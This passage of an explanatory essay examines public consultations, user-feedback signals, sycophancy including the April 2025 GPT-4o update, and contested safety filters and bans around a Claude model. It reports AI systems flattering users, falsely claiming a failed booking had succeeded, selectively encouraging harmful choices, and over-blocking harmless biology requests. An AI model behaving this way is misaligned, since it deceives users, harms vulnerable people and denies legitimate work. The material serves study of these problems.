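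The short version apparently did no worse for leaving out the conflicting criteria. But the test measured agreement with the crowd's average, where a minority's wishes are hardest to see. If the one person in 17 who wanted Islamic context was the only one who knew rural Senegal, leaving out her view would barely change the score.

### Rules written by the public

In 2023, for *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in technology, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot. Participants used Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

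Polis sorts people into groups by how they vote. The researchers looked for statements that had support across the groups. They merged similar ones and reworded them as principles that a model could use to compare answers, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. About half of the ideas in the resulting public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

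The researchers then trained one model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, people found them similarly helpful and harmless, and their political leanings were similar. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias in all nine social categories of a test for stereotypes. This is good evidence that a developer can train on rules the public helped write without making the model noticeably worse, at least for a small model in 2023.

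Polis participants could raise subjects the organizers had not thought of, which OpenAI's survey didn't allow. But a short statement such as "the AI should be fair" can win broad support from people who would disagree about actual cases. OpenAI's participants ranked real answers, so they had to take a position on specific cases. The Polis process also excluded contested statements because it sought consensus, including some about whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty. A model still has to handle such questions, and the public constitution gives it little guidance on them.

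In 2024, Anthropic took a principle on respect for disability rights from this exercise and added it to the constitution it used for Claude 3. The exercise therefore affected a released product, but the effect was small relative to the 1,127 statements it collected.

### The invited reviewers of Claude's constitution

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution replaced the earlier list of principles with a long explanation. Staff wrote it, with the philosopher Amanda Askell as lead author, and asked outside reviewers and Claude models for comments. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, published in May 2026, describes the outside reviewers as people from different fields and traditions. It doesn't name them or identify any passage that changed because of them, so readers can't tell how much influence they had.

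The May announcement concerns a newer and broader effort. Over several months, Anthropic had met scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The meetings were mainly about how good character forms and holds up under pressure. Anthropic says it doesn't want to align Claude with any one tradition. It planned to meet legal scholars, psychologists, writers and civic institutions next, and to discuss AI's effects on work and the distribution of power.

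One of these conversations led to an experiment. Scholars of neuroscience and character formation had talked about how mentors can act as an outside conscience when someone is under pressure to do wrong. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a tool it could call during a task for a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude tended to use it just before consequential actions, often noting a conflict of interest of its own. When the researchers built the tool into the way Claude made decisions, Claude misbehaved markedly less often on several internal tests. They don't yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from the pause.

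Ranking four answers could not have produced that idea. In a long conversation, outsiders can question the developer's assumptions and contribute concepts it doesn't have. But Anthropic chooses whom to invite, and it has described no procedure for deciding what to do when, for example, a rabbi and a secular philosopher want different things from Claude. The company hopes that the conversations "might inform" the constitution, the values it trains Claude to have and the behaviour it tests, but that wording doesn't commit it to changing any of them.

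### Interviews conducted by a model

AI-led interviews combine some of the depth of a conversation with the reach of a survey. Researchers write the main questions, a model interviews each participant and adds follow-up questions based on the replies, and other models sort the transcripts into themes. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that Claude had interviewed 1,250 professionals about how they used AI at work. In 2026, the company published a study based on interviews with about 81,000 Claude users.

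These interviews can reveal things that nobody thought to ask about. Many of the professionals, for example, brought up the stigma of using AI in front of colleagues, which a ranking of chatbot answers would not have shown. A user can also explain that she wants blunt advice about her business plan but not about her divorce.

The same method can hide what people said. No team could read 81,000 transcripts closely, so the researchers rely on a model to decide when two people are making the same point, and an unusual complaint may be counted under a common heading. The participants also all use the product and are willing to talk to it, so people who avoid chatbots are missing. The interviews asked about people's hopes, worries and habits, which staff would still have to translate into rules. If someone said "I worry about becoming dependent on it", for example, staff would have to decide how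 often Claude should tell users to think for themselves.

### Legitimacy without a binding vote

OpenAI gives legitimacy as a key goal of its survey. The argument is that most people never change a chatbot's default settings, so the company's choices about politics or sex apply to hundreds of millions of people who had no part in them. Even a rough survey can show staff that their own intuitions are unusual. OpenAI also released the survey data, so outsiders can check its reading of the results, and published its reasons for setting some proposals aside. People who press a feedback button rarely get such data or explanations.

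Critics can reply that the company controls every step. OpenAI picked the prompts, recruited the participants, built the ranker and drafted the proposals, and its staff made the final decisions. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec, and a broad set of internal stakeholders approves the updates, but the public has no role in that process. A company could use such a survey, and a figure like 80% agreement, to claim public backing for rules it had already chosen. OpenAI concedes that a heavily automated process may not offer enough legitimacy, because people find the automated parts hard to interpret.

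A binding vote would also have problems. Many participants favoured tailored political content, and binding rankings could have made mass political manipulation easier in countries where nobody had taken part. OpenAI says that more consequential changes need further deliberation and expert input, which is reasonable when participants have judged each answer in isolation. But that is also a reason to give participants more information and time before asking them again, and OpenAI lists both as improvements its methods still need.

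A developer could also commit to rules for a consultation while keeping the final decision, including the right to refuse a popular change. It could let participants choose some of the questions, and promise in advance to show them the proposed wording and publish any objections next to its decision. Participants could then say publicly if they thought the developer had misunderstood them.

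## Feedback buttons and other signals from users

Anyone who uses a chatbot can rate an answer by pressing a button under it, whereas a public consultation reaches about a thousand people. These ratings cost the company almost nothing and come from people with real questions, but each one carries very little information. A company can use them either to find faults in a model or to train the next one.

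### After a thumbs-down

When a user presses thumbs up or thumbs down, the company usually saves the conversation along with the rating. At OpenAI, the whole conversation may then be used for training even if the user has opted out, and authorised staff may read it. Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than ordinary ones, which allowed Sharma, McCain and colleagues to study more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude from late 2024 to late 2025 in *Who's in Charge?* (2026). The researchers used automated tools and state that nobody viewed user data without permission.

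*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the records Meta kept when it trained a model on the heart emoji that users can add to its chatbot's messages. Each record held up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's answer, and a 1 if the user had added a heart or a 0 if not.

Companies use ratings for monitoring, comparison tests and training. In monitoring, staff watch for a change in ratings after a release. In a comparison test, or A/B test, the company gives some users a new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and how people use the product, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In training, ratings become part of the reward.

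### Why serious harms fit the buttons badly

*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 products with generative AI features, eight of which had no way to give feedback on those features. The researchers then asked 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and legal staff, to each assess the feedback tools in three products. Finally, they built a prototype and watched 13 eBay users try to report an imagined problem, such as a biased or inaccurate answer.

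Users readily chose thumbs-down for an unhelpful answer. When the problem seemed more serious, some skipped the thumbs and searched the menus for a way to report it or contact customer support. Some thought the thumbs were just a vote and didn't expect them to open a form. Others wanted to tell the chatbot itself and expected it to discuss the problem with them properly.

The forms that the buttons opened always listed faults such as irrelevance or inaccuracy, but only sometimes harm, bias or offensive content. The woman who got bad advice about ibuprofen and warfarin might therefore find "inaccurate" on the list but no way to report that the error was dangerous. Users took "unsafe" to mean physical danger and overlooked harassment, and they doubted that they could recognise a legal or privacy violation. Adding a flag next to the thumbs confused some users, so Frik and colleagues recommend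 keeping the thumbs for every kind of problem and adding a separate "Report a problem" option in a menu.

Most of the products didn't explain who would see the feedback, what data would go with it or whether the company would train on it. Some showed a privacy notice only after they had sent the vote. Users also disagreed about whether they were rating one answer or the whole feature, and the company can't tell which they meant from a thumbs-down. Some users doubted anyone would read their comments. Frik and colleagues suggest thanking users and assuring them that the company takes feedback seriously, even though it probably won't reply individually.

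The 13 users were all American eBay customers aged 36 to 70, and shopping tools give few answers that could cause serious physical harm. eBay funded two of the researchers, employed the other two, and edited the manuscript to protect confidential information. Readers can easily check the missing categories and late privacy notices on the screens, but the evidence on how users react to serious harms is limited.

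### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It became a public problem for OpenAI in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model.

The update introduced a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes to memory and newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI later concluded that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

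The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, users were also more likely to return daily to this version, called HH internally. None of the tests OpenAI required before launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released it.

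The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and were more concerned about tone and style. In the newspaper's account, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected to its over-the-top validation of users and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If that is right, OpenAI overruled a specific warning about sycophancy.

The release began on 24 April and reached all users the next day. People soon posted examples of its flattery online. One wrote "Oh God, please stop this" after ChatGPT praised them for saying "something deep as hell without flinching", according to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. OpenAI found that the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

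By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the restored version, from March, also had problems with sycophancy.

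OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Days later, it promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when A/B test results were good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even small updates.

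In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said that user feedback had "likely" amplified the change. This is a narrower claim than the common one that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings caused the whole episode. OpenAI's account doesn't describe training the same update without the reward based on those ratings, which would have shown how much difference the reward made.

### Approval now, harm later

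Like paid raters, users usually judge an answer before they know its consequences, which may also affect other people. Suppose a woman shows a chatbot an angry message she has written to her sister. The chatbot calls it brave and honest, and she presses thumbs-up and sends the message. A week later, her sister has stopped speaking to her. The company still has her thumbs-up on record as a sign of satisfaction, and her sister had no way to rate the answer.

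Researchers had warned about training on approval well before 2025. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The researchers also analysed 15,000 comparisons by paid raters. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer a rater preferred. However, raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

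In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model had to book a trip with a tool that always failed. The users rated it badly when it mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of travelling.

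In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Only 2% of them would reward encouragement, but the model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving the others sensible advice. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy. Using another model to filter out bad conversations during training reduced the problem in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

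Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to be exploitable and concede that some of the feedback was unrealistic, so the experiment can't show how often real users would reward such behaviour. But it shows that a model's average rating can improve while the model treats a small group of users very badly.

### Hearts in a live product

Han and colleagues trained a reward model on heart reactions from real users of Meta's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart, but the researchers raised the share to 10% in the million examples they used for training. The model estimates p, the chance that a message would get a heart. A message with a heart adds −ln(p) to the loss, and a message without one adds −ln(1 − p), whether the user hated it or loved it but didn't mark it.

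They combined this reward with separate rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3). They then tested three versions of the chatbot on at least a million prompts each.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million answers | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

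Safety scores fell too. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, and the chatbot's tone became more cheerful. Users often add a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight sometimes repeatedly said goodbye to users who had typed something unclear. Both trained versions also ended answers with a question about half as often.

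The heart-based reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones and tended to mark down correct refusals. Han and colleagues tried to filter out examples that penalised safe behaviour, but this made little difference, so they relied on the safety reward to compensate.

The thumbs data in *Who's in Charge?* offers more direct evidence about delayed harm. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations in which Claude might distort users' beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgments or personal decisions. These conversations got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. But the share was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice or sent a message it drafted, and showed signs of regretting it. The share stayed above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, presumably because they hadn't noticed anything wrong.

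Severe cases were rare, and the most common type occurred in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary conversations. The study also couldn't show how the same users would have rated a more challenging answer. A reward model that Anthropic trained to reward helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged such answers, so a developer can train on human preferences without reproducing everything that earns a thumbs-up.

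### How much people prefer agreement

Recent work suggests that people don't simply want a chatbot to agree with them. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic. They used an AI grader to judge whether users' claims were valid and how far each answer endorsed them. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

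| Who chose between the answers | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid workers playing the user (HH-RLHF) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Visitors to a public website (Chatbot Arena) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference was weak, and the two answers were most often equally agreeable. The large exception was Chatbot Arena, where people bring their own questions. They favoured answers that endorsed invalid moral claims, such as a user's insistence that she was right to humiliate a colleague. Of the three groups, these visitors are the most like people who rate a chatbot's answers with the thumbs buttons, so the result gives reason for caution about training on user ratings in particular. The annotators in the five-country project slightly preferred answers that didn't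 endorse such claims, which suggests that developers can reduce the problem by changing whom they ask and how.

Other parts of development also contribute to sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compared preference data with the example answers that developers use in fine-tuning, and found similar levels of sycophancy in both. The preference data was more sycophantic for only one model, OLMo 3. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that placing a profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points across 14 models. A company that stopped training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would still have to deal with sycophancy from its example answers and memory features.

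### Rephrasing, replying and leaving

Most users never press a feedback button, but their behaviour also gives clues about whether they were satisfied. Someone who asks the same question again in different words was probably dissatisfied. Developers call this implicit feedback, and it also includes corrections, requests for missing detail, and whether the user replies or comes back the next day.

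Feedback in users' messages is difficult to count. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of users' later messages. *WildReward* (2026) examined 10,000 follow-up messages and found that about 82% contained no explicit feedback, while 17% were negative. Definitions probably explain much of the difference, since Liu and colleagues counted rephrasing and requests for clarification as negative feedback. Automatic detection is also unreliable. When GPT-4o-mini searched whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that the researchers had labelled as feedback.

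Praise can mislead too. Liu and colleagues found that some users praised a model for complying with harmful requests, often to encourage it to go further. In *WildReward*, users complained when a model had correctly refused a sensitive request. A developer who treated every complaint as a sign of a fault would train the model to stop refusing.

Using the wording of users' complaints, which seems more useful than a simple plus or minus, improved training only sometimes. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that had drawn complaints, then trained two small models on the results. When GPT-4o-mini was given the complaint, the small models generally did better on a test of short questions but worse on a test of longer, more complex ones, possibly because complaints often add something the original question didn't ask for. Training on a user's request to "make it shorter" after reading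 an essay may teach the model to ignore the next user's request for detail.

Leaving is harder still to interpret, because a user may stop replying after getting the right answer or after giving up. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) tried to improve a chatbot with signals such as whether users replied. Annotators preferred several of the resulting versions overall, but rewarding replies or longer conversations tended to produce more controversial or unfriendly messages, possibly because provocation kept people talking. A signal that combined length with joy cut the share of controversial messages from 17% to 8.5%. The signals that taught Pang's chatbot to prolong conversations and Meta's to end them did not measure whether users had got what they needed.

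### An alarm or a target

The GPT-4o episode is also evidence in favour of user feedback. OpenAI's automated tests didn't measure the behaviour that users were reporting, and they missed the fault. The company recognised it within three days of the launch, while monitoring signals that included users' feedback. OpenAI doesn't say whether the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings or the public complaints mattered more.

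Developers can use feedback to decide what to investigate, or they can train the model on it. Suppose 50 people press thumbs-down on answers about ibuprofen and 5,000 press thumbs-up. Staff could read the 50 conversations and ask a pharmacist about them. If the pharmacist found a dangerous error, the 5,000 approvals wouldn't matter, and if the model had been right, staff could dismiss the complaints. If developers trained on the ratings instead, the model would change without anyone asking why users gave them, and the 5,000 would probably outweigh the 50.

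Training a chatbot on a rating can also make the rating less useful for spotting bad versions. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the heart-based reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the number of hearts users gave. Han and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores, alongside other checks, to decide which versions to release. But Meta hadn't trained those ten versions directly on hearts. Once Meta did train versions this way, a version could score well by saying goodbye, so a high score was weaker evidence that users were better off.

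A/B tests carry some of the same risk. A company that always releases the version users like best is selecting for approval, even if it never trains on their ratings. OpenAI did something close to this when it released HH despite its testers' doubts.

Ratings also fail as a warning when the people at risk are pleased. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), another reprint of the investigation, describes strange emails that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders began receiving in March 2025, before the update. The users who wrote them said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. These users would probably have pressed thumbs-up, and only someone who read their messages could have seen a reason to worry.

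Some users also want affirmation for understandable reasons. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) found that people dealing with trauma or isolation often sought it, and users later campaigned to keep GPT-4o. Their approval is evidence of what they value, but a company can't use it to determine whether the chatbot is good for them.

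A developer could learn more by asking a sample of users a week later how the advice had turned out. If it kept those answers out of training, they would remain an independent check on the model. The woman could then report what effect her message had, but her sister would still need another way to reach the company.

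## Contesting safety filters and account bans

A feedback button lets people judge an answer they received, but sometimes a safety measure withholds the answer or bans the user. The user then has to persuade the company that it misjudged her, and the company has reasons not to tell her exactly what it was looking for.

### How a classifier draws the line

A safety classifier is usually a smaller AI model that estimates how likely a request or answer is to be dangerous. The developer picks a threshold, and the system blocks or reroutes whatever scores above it. Companies often run several classifiers together. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a set of them, each monitoring for one type of harm during the conversation. Some classifiers work in two steps. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the cybersecurity filter on Claude Opus 5 checks the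 model's internal activity on every request, then passes anything suspicious to a second model, which judges the request and the answer.

A lower threshold catches more requests, both dangerous and harmless. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot receives a million biology questions a day, and 100 of them come from people trying to make a weapon.

| Score needed for a block | Dangerous requests caught, out of 100 | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are false alarms |
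|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70 | 1,000 | 93.5% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10,000 | 99.1% |
| 0.1 | 99 | 100,000 | 99.9% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier is wrong about only 1% of harmless requests, which sounds accurate. But harmless requests outnumber dangerous ones by about 10,000 to 1, so that 1% comes to 10,000 people, against 90 real catches. In general,

share of blocks that are correct = b × c / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

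where b is the share of requests that are dangerous, c is the share of those that the classifier catches, and f is the share of harmless requests it blocks. With b = 0.0001, c = 0.9 and f = 0.01, fewer than 1 block in 100 is correct. When misuse is this rare, even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms.

The developer can therefore be right to keep the filter even if blocked users are right that nearly all of them are innocent. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 catches nine more dangerous requests and blocks 90,000 more harmless ones, or 10,000 for each extra catch. That ratio would be unreasonable for stopping spam, but it might be justified for stopping a biological weapon, especially if the harmless users still get an answer from a weaker model. Complaints can't settle whether the threshold is right, because they come almost entirely from people who were blocked, and someone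 whose dangerous request got through has no reason to complain.

### The biology filter on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer most biology and chemistry questions instead of Fable. The app notified users each time this handover, called a fallback, happened. Anthropic estimated that all of Fable's filters affected fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes sessions by programmers and office workers, so a biologist could have triggered the filters much more often.

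Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic widened the filter because it worried that well-resourced groups might use the new model for dangerous research. Part of its evidence came from an exercise described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model. Six teams, each pairing biology with AI expertise, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Three teams included plant disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams, which suggests that the model made up for the generalists' lack of specialist knowledge. Six teams is a very small sample, but a developer worried about weapons would have reason to take the result seriously.

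Harmful biology requests are also hard to distinguish from legitimate ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Similarly, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic calls such work dual-use, and points out that people with bad intentions know how to disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

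Anthropic later acknowledged that it had launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked, expecting many false positives. It said the alternative was to delay the model's general release by weeks or months. Launching earlier let users in other fields use the model sooner and let Anthropic sell it sooner, while people with biology questions bore much of the burden.

*It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) reported a day after the launch that customers were being refused answers to harmless questions. According to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". A researcher who works on language models for genomes commented online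 that they wouldn't even try to talk to Fable. These anecdotes are good evidence that the filter blocked harmless work, but they can't show how often.

The harm from a false positive also varied. The woman who asked about ibuprofen for her father would probably have been redirected to Opus 4.8, whose answer might well have covered the interaction with warfarin. But a biologist designing a protein lost the capability she had chosen Fable for.

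### The August change

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a narrower filter. Its staff had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", its rules on what to block and allow, to describe harmless uses in much more detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research.

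In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Users could now expect far fewer when asking about symptoms, lab results or school biology, and clinicians could get more help with their work. But questions to Fable about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, which had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback for biology. Anthropic conceded that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

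It is unclear what the 85% covers. The August announcement applies it to biology-related fallbacks in general, but Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the launch page for the next version, applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the second description is right, a professional biologist may have noticed little difference.

Neither page gives the number of false positives before or after the change. In the invented example, an 85% cut in blocks at the lowest threshold would leave about 15,000 a day, nearly all of them still false positives. Anthropic says the classifier has become better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, but it doesn't say how many dangerous requests the new filter misses. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from more accurate classification and how much from accepting more risk.

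### How much the complaints achieved

Anthropic had promised to narrow the filter before users could complain about it, so the narrowing does not show that the company gave in to complaints. It made the promise in the launch announcement and promised more precise detection in the system card. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch. Anthropic expected fallbacks on harmless requests to decline as testing continued.

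Anthropic also required all Fable 5 traffic to be stored for 30 days, partly to identify false positives. Staff could therefore have found wrongly blocked questions about lab results even if nobody had reported one. Some narrowing would almost certainly have happened without the complaints.

Complaints may still have affected how soon Anthropic acted and which subjects it dealt with first. The Fable 5.1 page describes the more precise filters as part of the company's response to customer feedback. But the August announcement doesn't mention any user report that changed a rule, and the only feedback it describes on the new rules came from experts. A count of reports by subject, published with the list of new exemptions, would be much better evidence of influence.

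Users who think Fable has wrongly blocked them can choose "Send feedback". Anthropic says in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* that these reports help it narrow the filters, but it doesn't promise a reply or a second look at the request. The filters check everything the model reads, including files, search results and memories of past chats, so a block may come from something the user never typed, and the user may not know what to dispute. To disrupt coordinated attacks on the filters, Anthropic also charges for biology requests that it blocks before Fable has written anything, so a student with a harmless question could pay for both the refusal and the answer from Opus.

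### Access for approved researchers

A virologist who works on a blocked subject gains little by reporting false positives, because Anthropic intended the filter to block that work. She has to show that the company can trust her. At launch, Anthropic planned to give a small number of life scientists access without the biology and chemistry filters. It later set up the Life Sciences Verification Program in partnership with the US government. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1, but with looser filters for vetted users. When Fable 5.1 came out, only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. Life scientists can now apply for access to its successor, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

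OpenAI has a similar scheme for selected institutions that already have service agreements with it. *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. For trusted access to its models for biology, OpenAI asks applicants to prove their identity and affiliation, and to describe a research purpose that fits their institution's mission.

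Vetting makes sense under the formula above. If misuse is much rarer among approved virologists than among the public, blocking their questions prevents less harm, so the developer can reasonably set a higher threshold for blocking them. The developer also knows whom to hold responsible if something goes wrong.

The drawback is that people without an institution have nobody to vouch for them. An independent researcher, or a patient reading about her own rare disease, may have a good reason to ask about toxins. Approved researchers also stop running into the public filter, so the people best able to spot its mistakes have less reason to report them. This resembles Hirschman's account of exit and voice, in which the best-informed critics may be the first to leave.

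### The limit on AI development that users couldn't see

Fable 5 also had a filter for work on building advanced AI models, because Anthropic was concerned that Fable could speed up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards. The original system card, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, said this filter would "not be visible to the user". Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful, for example by altering the prompt or the model's internal activity. The company estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

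Suppose an engineer asked for help with software for training a large model and got a mediocre plan. She would probably have blamed the model or her own question. She couldn't have reported a false positive, because she wasn't told that a filter had intervened. Anthropic would also have lost a way to check its belief that the filter made very few mistakes. People could object to the policy only because the company had disclosed it, in one paragraph of a 319-page document, and even those who objected couldn't tell whether it had affected their own work.

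The criticism started within hours of the launch. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that labs use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, wrote in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that the silent manipulation damaged his trust more than an open restriction would have.

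The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and developers using Fable through their own software would receive a reason for each refusal. The company revised the system card on 11 June.

The evidence that complaints caused this change is much stronger than it is for the change in biology. Anthropic had defended the hidden limit in writing and had not promised to reveal it, yet it reversed its position in about a day. But it only made the restriction visible, while Willison wanted it dropped entirely. The critics also had large audiences and could reach journalists, unlike most people who press "Send feedback". ChatGPT users also objected to OpenAI's rerouting of emotional conversations, as part of a wider protest.

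### What appeal figures can show

A ban is far more serious than a fallback, since the user loses the whole service. The grounds Anthropic lists include repeated violations of its usage policy, breaches of its terms of service and opening an account from an unsupported country. A banned user can log in, fill out a form and ask the company's Safeguards team to investigate. On its help page, Anthropic gives no deadline for a decision and warns that replies are taking longer than normal. Users who have only received a warning can dispute it by email.

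Anthropic publishes totals every six months. The late 2025 figures come from the January edition of its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and the early 2026 figures come from its July update.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans reversed on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals per 100 bans | 3.6 | 3.5 |
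| Reversals per 100 appeals | 3.3 | 10.6 |
| Reversals per 100 bans | 0.12 | 0.37 |

The last two rows don't show how often bans are wrong, because about 96 of every 100 bans never led to an appeal. Many of those accounts may have belonged to spammers who opened new ones. Others may have belonged to innocent people who gave up, didn't know they could appeal or switched to a rival chatbot. A company would therefore be mistaken to cite the last row as evidence that it almost never bans the wrong person, as would a critic who cited the row above it as evidence that the company gets one ban in ten wrong.

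If every banned user who didn't appeal deserved the ban, and Anthropic judged every appeal correctly, the 42,000 bans reversed in early 2026 would be the only mistakes. If those who didn't appeal were innocent as often as those who did, about 1.2 million bans would have been wrong. The true number is probably between these figures, since innocent people have more reason to appeal. But Anthropic's own staff decide the appeals, so the count of reversals omits any mistaken bans they uphold. It may also include some correct bans, since staff may sometimes restore an account as a second chance.

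Several things could explain the jump from 3.3 to 10.6 reversals per 100 appeals. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned nearly eight times as many accounts, or reviewed appeals more generously, or had to undo one large batch of wrongful bans. Some appeals will also have been about bans from an earlier period. The company doesn't break down the figures by reason for the ban, so a user banned for being in an unsupported country counts the same as someone banned over a misread conversation.

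A developer could estimate the error rate by having independent reviewers examine a random sample of, say, 2,000 bans, whether or not anyone had appealed them. The same method would work for blocked biology questions.

### Rights to a reason and a review

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which covers online services that store or spread content for their users, gives users stronger rights than a voluntary appeal form does. Article 17 requires a service that suspends an account for illegal content or a breach of its terms to explain the facts and the rule it relied on, and to say whether it used automated tools. Article 20 requires online platforms to accept free complaints for at least six months after a decision, and doesn't let them resolve those complaints by automated systems alone. Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified outside body, although its decision doesn't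 bind the platform.

These rights were designed for social media and online marketplaces, and they may not cover most of what happens in a chatbot. Anthropic states in its report under the Act that the Act covers only some aspects of Claude.ai. A person banned for what she typed in a private conversation may therefore have no right under the Act to an outside review. The rights fit a fallback even less well, because a fallback changes which model answers her but doesn't restrict her account. Complaints to AI regulators are a separate route.

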